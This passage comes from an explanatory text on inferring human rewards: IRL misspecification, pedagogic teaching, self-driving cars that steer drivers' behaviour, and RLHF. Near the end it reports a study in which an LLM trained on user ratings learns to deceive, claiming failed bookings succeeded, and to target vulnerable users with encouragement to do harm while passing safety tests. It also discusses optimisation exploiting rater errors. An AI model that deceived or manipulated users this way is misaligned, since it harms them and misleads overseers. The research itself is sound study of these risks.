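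The 2023 paper also found that the usual models tolerate no error in the discount factor γ or in the learner's assumptions about how the world responds to actions. But Skalse and Abate counted an inferred reward as either correct or incorrect, and presumed that a nearly correct γ would give a nearly correct reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee this.

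To see their argument, suppose a person can go straight to the front door or stop at a letterbox first. Two reward functions are identical except that the second adds 90 points for the step to the letterbox and subtracts 100 for the step from there to the door. If the person's γ is 0.9, the later step counts for nine-tenths as much, so the changes cancel (90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0) and people with either reward function behave the same way. If γ is 0.95, the second reward function makes the letterbox route worth 5 points less, so a person who would prefer that route by 3 points under the first function prefers going straight to the door by 2 points under the second.

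A robot that wrongly assumes γ is 0.95 sees the same behaviour from both people and draws the same conclusion about them, so it must be wrong about at least one. If the error in γ is smaller, the added and subtracted amounts have to be larger, but the theory sets no limit on their size.

A mistaken model of the world causes similar trouble. Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of these landings, and another subtracts 1 for landing straight to the right and adds 2 for landing on either diagonal, which also averages 1. The two lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If every step went straight, however, the first would reward going right and the second would punish it.

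Skalse and Abate measure such errors with a distance between two rewards, based on how they rank behaviour. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated, as they are for almost all pairs of rewards. They found that any error in γ or in the model of the world, however small, can leave the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one.

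By this measure, even a tiny misreading of behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. A noisy-rational person takes the path 50.5% of the time if they find it 0.02 points better than the lawn, and 49.5% of the time if they find it 0.02 points worse. Little is at stake in either case, and Skalse and Abate agree that this case is not very worrying on its own. But excluding tiny rewards does not solve the problem, because two reward functions can share large terms that cancel out, like the 90 and the 100, and differ only in the small part that determines the ranking.

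### Why both sets of results can be true

Hong and colleagues showed that a small error in γ leads to a small divergence, and so to a small error in the reward if behaviour is log-concave. Skalse and Abate showed that an arbitrarily small error in γ can lead to a reward that is almost unrelated to the true one. The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions and measure different things.

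| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the learner considers | A family in which one setting fits best | Any reward function, with many fitting equally well |
| Size of the reward error | Distance between parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank behaviour |
| What the guarantee has to cover | The average data set, if behaviour is log-concave | Every possible true reward |

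Assuming a single best fit excludes pairs like the two letterbox rewards. In the grid experiments, the value of the goal was the only unknown, so the robot could not move points from one step to another. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward stays in the set. This condition matters, since the robot arm's short list of features left out what people wanted.

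Skalse and Abate also criticise the distance between parameters as a measure. Doubling every reward can change the parameters a lot without changing what anyone should do. Reversing the sign of very small rewards barely changes the parameters but reverses every recommendation. Hong and colleagues acknowledged that better measures exist. They had avoided measuring performance because the robot might later act in an environment that magnifies any small difference between the inferred reward and the true one, so no general bound on performance is possible.

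Log-concavity is the other point of dispute. Skalse and Abate call it "a rather opaque condition" that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. In *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan said that log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". But the theorem doesn't cover behaviour that is almost log-concave, and Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the theorem when the condition fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it. The case for optimism therefore rests more on the experiments than on the theorem.

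### Errors in ordinary records of behaviour

Hong and colleagues' experiments gave the robot clean data on a known task. In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans considered a learner that used everyday records of what people do. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the learner will conclude that they intend to keep resetting them.

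They also simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The learner modeled Alice as noisy-rational, with an unknown amount of noise. After six days it was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she finally did it, the learner attributed the whole episode to noise and returned almost to its starting belief, much as the robot arm did after a push it could not explain. A second learner, which allowed for Alice giving in to temptation, never became confident that she did not care.

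Long-term plans create a subtler problem. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that believes they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A learner that understands the goal but is slightly wrong about how the person plans might do worse, so choosing between the two by accuracy could favour the wrong reward. The mistake would show only if a shortcut to the goal appeared and the person took it. An average over the situations a person encounters, like the one in Hong and colleagues' theorem, gives little weight to the single day on which the person achieves the goal.

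One reply is that the way a person does the boring job would reveal its purpose to a learner that looked closely enough. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable, but point out that language models built on grammatical structure had predicted text less well than simpler models that ignored it. They add that companies mostly have short records of many people and rarely a long record of one person. Even long records are one-sided, since they might show a student reading course notes online but not the exam the reading was for. The comparisons used in RLHF are also short records, since they usually don't show how an answer later worked out for anyone.

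### What carries over to reward models

Neither side's theorems apply directly to a reward model with billions of parameters. Swapping two units in a neural network, along with all their connections, changes the network's parameters but not its scores, so the distance between parameters is a poor guide to how much two reward models disagree. The swap also rules out strong log-concavity, which would require the parameters halfway between the two versions to make every possible choice more likely than either version does. That is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1.

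Some of Hong and colleagues' reasoning still holds when applied to scores instead. The Bradley–Terry formula is log-concave in the gap between two scores. If raters roughly follow the formula, a reward model that predicts their choices well must have roughly the right gaps for the kinds of answers they compared, although the gaps are less reliable where raters nearly always agree. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) similarly states its guarantees in terms of the predicted choices, and it relates the learner's losses to the total amount by which several imperfect sources depart from ideal feedback.

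As RLHF trains the language model, its answers become less like the ones that raters compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves one error bound for answers like the original ones and another for a method that reweights the comparisons to account for this shift.

A small average error gives little protection against this kind of search. Suppose 1% of a model's answers have a fault that raters miss, and the reward model gives every answer the same score except that it scores the faulty ones 3 points too high. In the last section's formula for RLHF, c is the strength of the penalty for straying. If c is 1, training raises the share of faulty answers to 17%. If c is 0.5, the share rises to 80%. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives the general condition: stronger optimisation increases the share of cases with biased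 feedback whenever those cases tend to score higher than the rest. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) analyses a related error, in which raters have false beliefs about what the AI system can do. It calculates how much this error raises the probability of a single overvalued action.

Skalse and Abate's worst-case approach is more relevant to RLHF than it may be to a robot in a small grid. Hong and colleagues could reasonably object that nobody arranges for a person's errors to fall in the worst places. The optimiser in RLHF doesn't affect where raters make mistakes either, but it finds the answers for which those mistakes matter most.

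*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) is a theoretical paper on how much data a learner needs when raters do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. It reports that the number of comparisons needed for n answers grows roughly as n log n if the formula is exact, and as n² if raters depart from it at all. For 1,000 answers, ignoring other factors, that means about 7,000 comparisons versus a million. Under the exact formula, each comparison also gives information about other pairs, but much less of that information carries over if every pair can deviate in its own way. The result allows for deviations chosen by an adversary, and the paper says it does not make RLHF useless.

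More data may not help if the errors are systematic. Gaikwad offers a formula for how many queries a learner needs when feedback is biased in a small share of cases, but assumes the learner can see whether a label favours the better answer. In reality the learner sees only the label, which is the same whether the chosen answer is better or the rater has been fooled. Even a learner that knew which cases were affected would still need evidence from another source about which answer is better.

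*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning a human model from examples with known rewards instead of assuming one. Shah and colleagues also learned the model this way in one version of their grid experiments. Dragan concluded from the theory that better human models would probably lead to better reward models. After years of "very little progress" on modelling people, Dragan hoped that large models' understanding of human behaviour might help.

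## People who choose their actions in order to teach

The models of human behavior so far describe a person who acts on their wants without considering what the robot will learn. Someone who knows a robot is learning from them may act differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook showing a complete beginner how to cook a chicken. The cook might make a point of washing their hands thoroughly after touching the raw meat, so that the beginner notices the danger.

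Researchers call a person's behaviour literal if the person is just doing the task, and pedagogic if the person chooses it partly to inform the learner. A literal robot assumes that people's behaviour is literal, as the robots in the earlier examples did. A pragmatic robot assumes that it is pedagogic and interprets it accordingly.

### An exaggerated walk

In the path-and-lawn example, suppose the person cares only about time and wants the robot to know it. Besides taking the path or crossing the lawn, they could walk a loop on the lawn, which takes as long as the path and covers twice as much grass as going straight across. With β = 1 and equal initial belief in the two possibilities, a literal robot would draw these conclusions:

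| Route | Score if the person cares only about time | Score if they also mind the grass | Robot's belief that they care only about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | −5 | −5 | 11% |
| Straight across the lawn | −3 | −7 | 87% |
| Loop on the lawn | −5 | −13 | 99.7% |

The person scores two points less by taking the loop than by going straight across, but the loop practically rules out the other explanation. A literal person would take the loop only 11% of the time.

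In Ho and colleagues' model, a teacher is more likely to choose a demonstration d the more it would convince a literal robot of the truth:

P(d | θ) ∝ P_literal(θ | d)^α

A higher α makes the teacher stick more closely to the most convincing demonstrations. With α = 1, the person walks the loop 51% of the time. A pragmatic robot uses this formula in Bayes' rule instead of the noisy-rational one, so it also learns from what the person did not do. If it sees someone take the path, it assigns a 94% probability to their minding the grass, compared with 89% for the literal robot, because a teacher who didn't mind would probably have walked on it.

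Real teachers do exaggerate. Ho and colleagues asked people to move through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which took away points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who knew that another person would learn from their moves went out of their way to cross several safe colours, and sometimes looped back and forth between them.

### Cooking with a pragmatic robot

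Teaching is worthwhile when the robot's help depends on what it learns. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proved that in an assistance game, a person who acts as if they were alone may do worse than one who takes the robot's learning into account. Fisac, Gates, Dragan and colleagues (2017) then worked out how a robot should interpret a person who does this, in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*.

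In Fisac and colleagues' model, the person follows the noisy-rational formula, but an action's score includes its effect on the robot's belief and therefore on the help the robot will give. The robot uses the same formula to interpret the action. Because each side's behaviour depends on the other's, the researchers look for a pair of mutually consistent rules, which they call a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

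In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot fails to work out the recipe, but a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

Fisac and colleagues then simulated a kitchen with four possible recipes and compared how often each pair made the right one:

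| How reliably the person chooses | Literal person and literal robot | Teaching person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar advantage in larger cooking games, but the simulated people taught exactly as the pragmatic robot expected. Fisac and colleagues point out that even two willing partners can settle on different conventions. A person might press a blue button to ask for the blue object, but a robot could just as consistently take blue to mean red.

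### Which wrong assumption is safer?

A robot usually can't tell whether a person is pedagogic (choosing actions to teach it) or literal (just doing the task). Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one does more damage than the reverse. In their example, a robot must learn whether it may walk on grass when the grass and the pavement are equally good routes. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

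When a literal robot sees someone on the pavement, it becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden (1 / (1 + 0.5)). A pragmatic robot becomes certain. If the person was literal and just happened to choose the pavement, the pragmatic robot is certain of something false. Log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, gives this ranking if grass is allowed half the time:

| Robot | Person | Average log loss |
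|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.20 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.48 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | Infinite |

Milli and Dragan proved that the same order holds, allowing for ties, in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. A pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. Teaching a literal robot does no harm and may help, so a pedagogic person with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot. A literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so a literal person with a pragmatic robot cannot do better. The proof still holds when people teach imperfectly, as long as their teaching does not make things worse.

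They then tested the robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from about 60 people. There were three colours, each either safe or penalised, so the robot had to identify one of eight reward functions. As the theory predicted, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, even with people who were teaching, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant.

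Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), a separate study of teaching through a game, most people who taught by demonstration simply played for the highest score.

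But in the simulation the pragmatic robot still beat the literal one at 90%, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways Milli and Dragan had not identified. They think the stronger reason to use a literal robot is that it is robust to these unknown departures.

A more accurate model of the teachers did not help either. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's moves far better than a model of either alone, yet a robot using it inferred rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan proved that one model can predict people's actions better than another but infer what they want less accurately. Their proof uses a small data set in which the worse predictor happens to compensate for the robot's wrong prior, which designers can't count on. In the tile data, however, every reward function was equally common, as the robot assumed, so a wrong prior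 can't explain why the pragmatic robot did poorly there.

### Settling the goal in one step

By contrast, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it, and they demonstrate this with a block-building task.

The person and the robot have stacked two blocks and will add one each, with the person going first. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Call them the side shape and the mixed shape. A literal person who wants the side shape always places a block at the side, and one who wants the mixed shape does so half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the side shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side its belief is at most

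2b / (1 + b)

If b is 20%, this ceiling is 33%. The robot still rates the mixed shape as more likely, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. The same happens whenever b is below a third, and the person can't prevent it however carefully they choose.

A pragmatic robot avoids the ceiling by reasoning that someone who wanted the mixed shape would have started on top, since that move is unambiguous, so a block at the side must mean the side shape. If the person is perfectly reliable, the robot becomes certain after one move, but it is less certain when the person is less reliable. For b = 20% and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's default setting for the robot, their formulas give a belief in the side shape of 31% when the person's β is 1, 71% when it is 5 and 95% when it is 10.

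They prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game if two conditions hold. Every goal must have its own best teaching actions, shared with no other goal, and using them must not lose any points. This is a narrow class of games, because it requires at least as many distinct actions as goals and excludes the loop on the lawn, which lost two points. Their algorithm checks both conditions and gives no solution if either fails. The block-building test confirmed the calculations for two shapes across a range of initial beliefs, but had no human participants.

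Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. Their own example shows what that control can cost. Suppose one person in five wants the side shape, the robot knows this, and everyone chooses reliably. The robots would then build the right shape this often:

| | Pedagogic people | Literal people |
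|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

The literal robot always builds the mixed shape, so it fails everyone who wants the other shape. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape for anyone who knows the convention, but it fails half of the literal people who want the mixed shape. Both papers are right about this game, and the better choice of robot depends on how many users know that their first move is a signal.

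### Prompts as teaching

A user writes a prompt only for the model to read, so the prompt is a deliberate signal. A purely literal reading would often be useless. For example, someone who types "to English" under a paragraph is asking for a translation without saying so.

Users now leave more unsaid than they used to. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among requests to perform a task, the share that did not name the action rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. Longer conversations explain part of the rise, but the share also rose among opening messages, from 32.4% to 44.6%. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have come to expect the model to fill the gaps, though the change could also come from new users with different habits. Their preliminary sample from a forum for prompt-writing enthusiasts showed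 the opposite trend, towards spelling everything out.

A model that serves both groups faces the same mixture of people that hurt the pragmatic robot's performance. The lack of a request for a summary probably means something in an enthusiast's detailed prompt but probably nothing in a five-word one.

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tested whether language models adjust to the speaker. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 followed written instructions for building with blocks, some of which left out a colour or a number. One speaker, Pia, left out details only when they matched the previous structure, while the other, Lisa, also left them out when they did not. The models inferred Pia's missing details correctly between 88.8% and 98% of the time. When asked, GPT-5.1 and Gemini reported noticeably less confidence in their guesses about Lisa's instructions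 than about Pia's, and Claude reported slightly less.

In a second version, the models could give up 5 points to ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Context gave the right answer for only four of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions, so guessing would lose 3.3 points on average, while asking would gain 5. With Pia, guessing from context would gain 10. The best strategy was therefore to ask Lisa every time and never ask Pia.

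| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this strategy. GPT-5.1 noticed that Lisa was unreliable but still didn't ask. *PragReST* (2026) reports that training can make models better at finding implied meanings, but Lisa's instructions require the different skill of recognising when a particular person's omissions carry no meaning.

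### Are raters teaching?

The Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF treats raters as literal, since it doesn't account for raters who pick the answer that would teach the model most. Milli and Dragan's theorem makes this a sensible default when developers don't know whether raters are being literal or teaching, but the theorem assumes that any teaching conveys what the person really wants.

People may act differently when they know they are training an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI changed those choices to teach it to make fair offers, even when they would not benefit themselves. They continued to do this in a later session, after learning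 that their choices no longer trained anything. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants training an AI rejected unfair offers even when accepting would have earned them more overall, which suggests that they were following intuition rather than calculating what the AI would learn.

A literal learner would take those rejections as evidence of what the participants want for themselves. That reading is a mistake if the aim is to predict their ordinary choices, but it may be what the participants intended if the aim is an AI that makes fair offers. A pragmatic learner would also go wrong, because it assumes teachers calculate more than these people did.

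Users' follow-up messages offer clearer signals. If a chatbot answers a yes-or-no question at length, the user may reply, "I said YES or NO only." *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on such replies. The method calculates the probability the model gives each token of its original answer, first without the complaint in its context and then with it, and reinforces the tokens that become more likely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that learning from the content of such feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

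Milli and Dragan suggested making robots easier to teach instead of making them more pragmatic. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried a related approach by changing how people give feedback so that it fits the learner's assumptions. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle crossing a grid. In some pairs, one clip collected more points while the other showed better decisions. The usual formula assumes people choose the clip with more points, and an alternative assumes they choose the one with better decisions. Training people to use either standard brought their choices closer to it, and rewording the question sometimes did too. But when participants had to apply their training to a new task, training in one of the standards no longer had this effect, perhaps because the work had tired them.

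## Cars that change how other people drive

A robot can change its behaviour to affect what people do, just as a person teaching a robot changes their behaviour to affect what the robot does. When a car pulls into a gap on a motorway, the driver behind it usually brakes, and a self-driving car can take this into account when planning its own moves.

Self-driving cars traditionally predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way, as if each were an obstacle on a fixed course. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued that this makes a car defensive and hard for other drivers to read. They used inverse reinforcement learning to model what a driver wants, then had the car predict how that driver would respond to its actions and use those predictions to plan.

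### Planning through another driver's response

Suppose the car needs to move into the next lane, where a driver is a short distance behind. It can merge ahead of the driver or wait and merge behind them.

| Car's move | Driver's response | Car's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | Brake | −1 | −2 |
| Merge ahead | Keep speed | −50 | −50 |
| Wait | Brake | −5 | −2 |
| Wait | Keep speed | −5 | 0 |

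If a car predicts that another driver will keep their speed whatever the car does, it also predicts a collision if it merges ahead of them, so it waits. If it instead computes the driver's best response to each of its possible moves, it predicts that they will brake when it merges, so it does. Merging leaves the car 4 points better off than waiting, and the driver 2 points worse off.

In general, let x be the current positions and speeds, u_R the car's planned steering and acceleration, and u_H the driver's. The car solves one optimisation inside another:

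u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

R_H is the driver's reward function and R_R is the car's. Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so the car cannot list every option as the table does. It improves its plan by small adjustments, which means it has to know how each adjustment would shift the driver's best response. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis that describes the method in detail, derives this from the fact that the slope of the driver's reward is zero at its maximum. If the slope is to stay at zero when the car's plan changes, the driver's response must change at this rate:

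∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

For example, suppose a driver's reward is −(v − 30)² − (v − s)², where v is their speed and s is the speed of the car in front. Their best speed is halfway between 30 and s. The formula gives a rate of 0.5, so if the car in front slows by 2 metres per second, the driver slows by 1.

The car plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Its model assumes that the human driver correctly anticipates the car's next few moves and responds to them without trying to influence the car in return. This is a large simplification, because strictly the car and the driver are playing a game in which each reasons about the other. The model makes it because such games are too hard to compute, and Sadigh points out that people don't solve them in everyday tasks. Sadigh accepts that the assumption would fail with an adversarial driver.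 The driver's reward function came from demonstrations by one person, and its features included speed, position in the lane and closeness to other cars.

### What the drivers did

Sadigh and colleagues tested three effects on human drivers. To make a driver slow down, they subtracted the square of the driver's speed from the car's reward, and the car moved in front of the driver. To make a driver change lanes, they rewarded the car according to the driver's sideways position, and it blocked two lanes so that the driver moved into a third. When the goal was for the driver to go first at a crossing, the car backed up slightly. The car found these manoeuvres by searching for plans with a high reward, and nobody had programmed them as signals.

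Ten licensed drivers then met the car, and a comparison car whose reward covered only its own driving, in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Sadigh reports that people drove significantly more slowly when the car was rewarded for slowing them down (p < 0.0001). They also moved further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001), and went first at the crossing significantly more often (p < 0.0001), when the car was rewarded for getting them to do so. They did not behave exactly as the model predicted, but a model based on one person's driving was accurate enough for the car to push other people in a chosen direction. The study involved only one human driver at a time, and Sadigh notes that it is not obvious how to model several drivers reacting to each other.

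The researchers asked for the influence in these tests, but the car can also influence drivers as a way to reach its own goal. The 2016 paper reports that it merges in front of people to get there faster. The car in the table does this too, since its reward doesn't depend on whether the driver brakes. A later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reports that a car planning this way is more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles.

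An overview in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the resulting behaviour as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns instead that this kind of planning is starting to make cars more aggressive, and proposes a formal account of courtesy for designers to use. A simple form of courtesy would be for the car to count the driver's reward as well as its own. In the table, the car would still merge ahead if it gave both rewards equal weight, and would wait only if it gave the driver's reward more than twice the weight of its own.

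### Finding out what kind of driver it is

Merging ahead is a bad plan if the driver is looking at a phone. Suppose the car assigns a 20% probability to the driver being distracted and not braking. Its expected reward for merging ahead falls to −10.8, so waiting, at −5, is better. But if the car can edge towards the lane and watch for a reaction, it can merge ahead of attentive drivers and wait for distracted ones. If this test lowers the reward by half a point and is always accurate, the expected reward is −2.3, which is better than merging ahead or waiting without the test.

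Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a car that plans such tests. It keeps a belief b about what kind of driver it faces and updates the belief using the noisy-rational model. In the thesis, the car's reward at each step is

R_R + λ · (H(b before the response) − H(b after it))

where H measures uncertainty and λ sets how much the car values learning. On average, the drop in uncertainty is the mutual information between the kind of driver and their response.

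The researchers modelled a distracted driver as someone who puts less weight on avoiding collisions. A car that stays in its own lane learns little about the driver's attention, because attentive and distracted drivers may both carry on as before. The car therefore nudged into the driver's lane, braked in front of them or inched into a crossing. Eight people drove in the simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car identified both states significantly more accurately when it probed in these ways than when it only watched (p < 0.0001). It also adapted to what it learned, for example by returning to its own lane if the driver seemed distracted.

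Sadigh's thesis reports that the car's ordinary reward, which traded off safety against reaching a goal, did not always keep probing safe. In some cases the car came dangerously close to the person's car or collided with it. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept being probed. They also assumed that a driver's style stays fixed, although they recognised that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive.

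In a later simulation, described in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the car first tests how fast the driver behind it wants to go. Without the test, it would infer that they want to go only as fast as it does, since they can't go faster while stuck behind it. If they want to exceed a cutoff, such as 23 metres per second, the car slows down and blocks them until they change lanes.

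These cars show why a machine should model its effect on people, and why doing so is risky. A car needs such a model to avoid waiting for gaps that other drivers would make for it, but it then uses their reactions as a means to its own goals, and only the rest of its reward function protects them. The harm on the road is usually limited, because a driver who brakes loses a few seconds and still wants the same things as before. Sadigh's model assumes that the car's actions never change the driver's reward function. A chatbot, however, can affect what people believe and want, and the effect may last long after the conversation.

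### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train a language model on its users' ratings. Dragan was again one of the authors. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, simulated users gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings before the next round. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation:

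| Conversation | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs | Support for the idea | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | No mention of an error | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user tries it |
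| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Sadigh and colleagues had to build a model of the driver before their car could influence anyone, but nobody gave the language model an account of what users wanted or how they would react. It produced varied answers, and training reinforced the ones that users approved of. Developers can therefore create this kind of influence without intending to.

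Williams and colleagues also tested the first kind of conversation with a more realistic mix of users, in which most gave sensible feedback and a minority were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model could distinguish the two groups only by clues in each user's description. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give everyone else appropriate advice.

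Training favours this behaviour because it raises the average rating. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement +1 and good advice −1, while everyone else does the reverse. A model that always gives good advice has an average rating of 0.96, and one that encourages only the vulnerable users scores 1.00. A developer who looked only at the average would see a small improvement. Like the car that blocked only fast drivers, the model sorts people by how they will respond and treats them differently.

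Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

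The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the vulnerable ones to be gullible. Williams and colleagues call the third kind of conversation unrealistic because the harmful choice always turned out well for the user. In the first and last kinds, the model gave only one reply, so it was exploiting what users already wanted or believed. The study is good evidence about which behaviors are rewarded when models are trained on approval, but it does not measure how often chatbots manipulate real users or whether they change what anyone wants. Williams and colleagues argue that the problem would arise even if only a small fraction of users were exploitable, and they expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

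### Which wants count when wants can change

Better feedback would help with users who approve of things that harm them, but it would not settle what to do about someone whose wants have changed and who is sincerely satisfied. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes Alice's worries. She ends up eating badly and feeling happy about it, which would have horrified her earlier self.

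Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a reward function R_θ whose θ can change. Here θ stands for everything in a person's mind that affects their judgement, including beliefs and emotions. The machine's action a affects both the next state of the world, s′, and the person's next state of mind, θ′:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores each showing at −100. But the first one turns him into a believer, and a believer scores each showing at +100. The total for three showings depends on whose judgement counts, taking doing nothing as worth zero:

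| Wants used to judge each step | Total for three showings | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's wants at the time | +100 | Turns him into a believer |
| Bob's initial wants, if he was not a believer | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob's initial wants, if he was already a believer | +300 | Keeps him a believer |

The first row resembles a recommendation system trained to maximise clicks over time, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. The other two rows resemble training against a learned reward model. The last row shows that a fixed reward model carries a different danger, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, even though it might seem to remove any incentive to change people. The system acts on what Bob wanted when it learned his preferences, even if he would otherwise have outgrown those wants.

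Sadigh's car influenced people because it was optimizing its own reward. The system in the first row optimizes only Bob's reward and still has an incentive to change him, so designing a machine to optimize only the user's reward does not fully solve the problem of machines influencing people.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count. All either allowed influence that seems undesirable or were so cautious that in many settings the system's only option was to do nothing. Making the system plan less far ahead is a partial remedy. In Bob's case, a system that plans only one step ahead stops because of the −100. But Carroll and colleagues found that shorter planning can create other incentives to influence people.

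They also point out that no one can tell which answer is right from the numbers alone. Suppose the system offers Bob piano lessons, which he dreads at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same, but many people would now favour the influence. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's poker players, an observer needs a normative assumption that can't be inferred from the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat changing wants.

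The problem is easier when everyone agrees on how the person should change. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach for people learning to race drones in a simulator. The coach blends its own commands with the learner's:

action = λ · expert's action + (1 − λ) · learner's action

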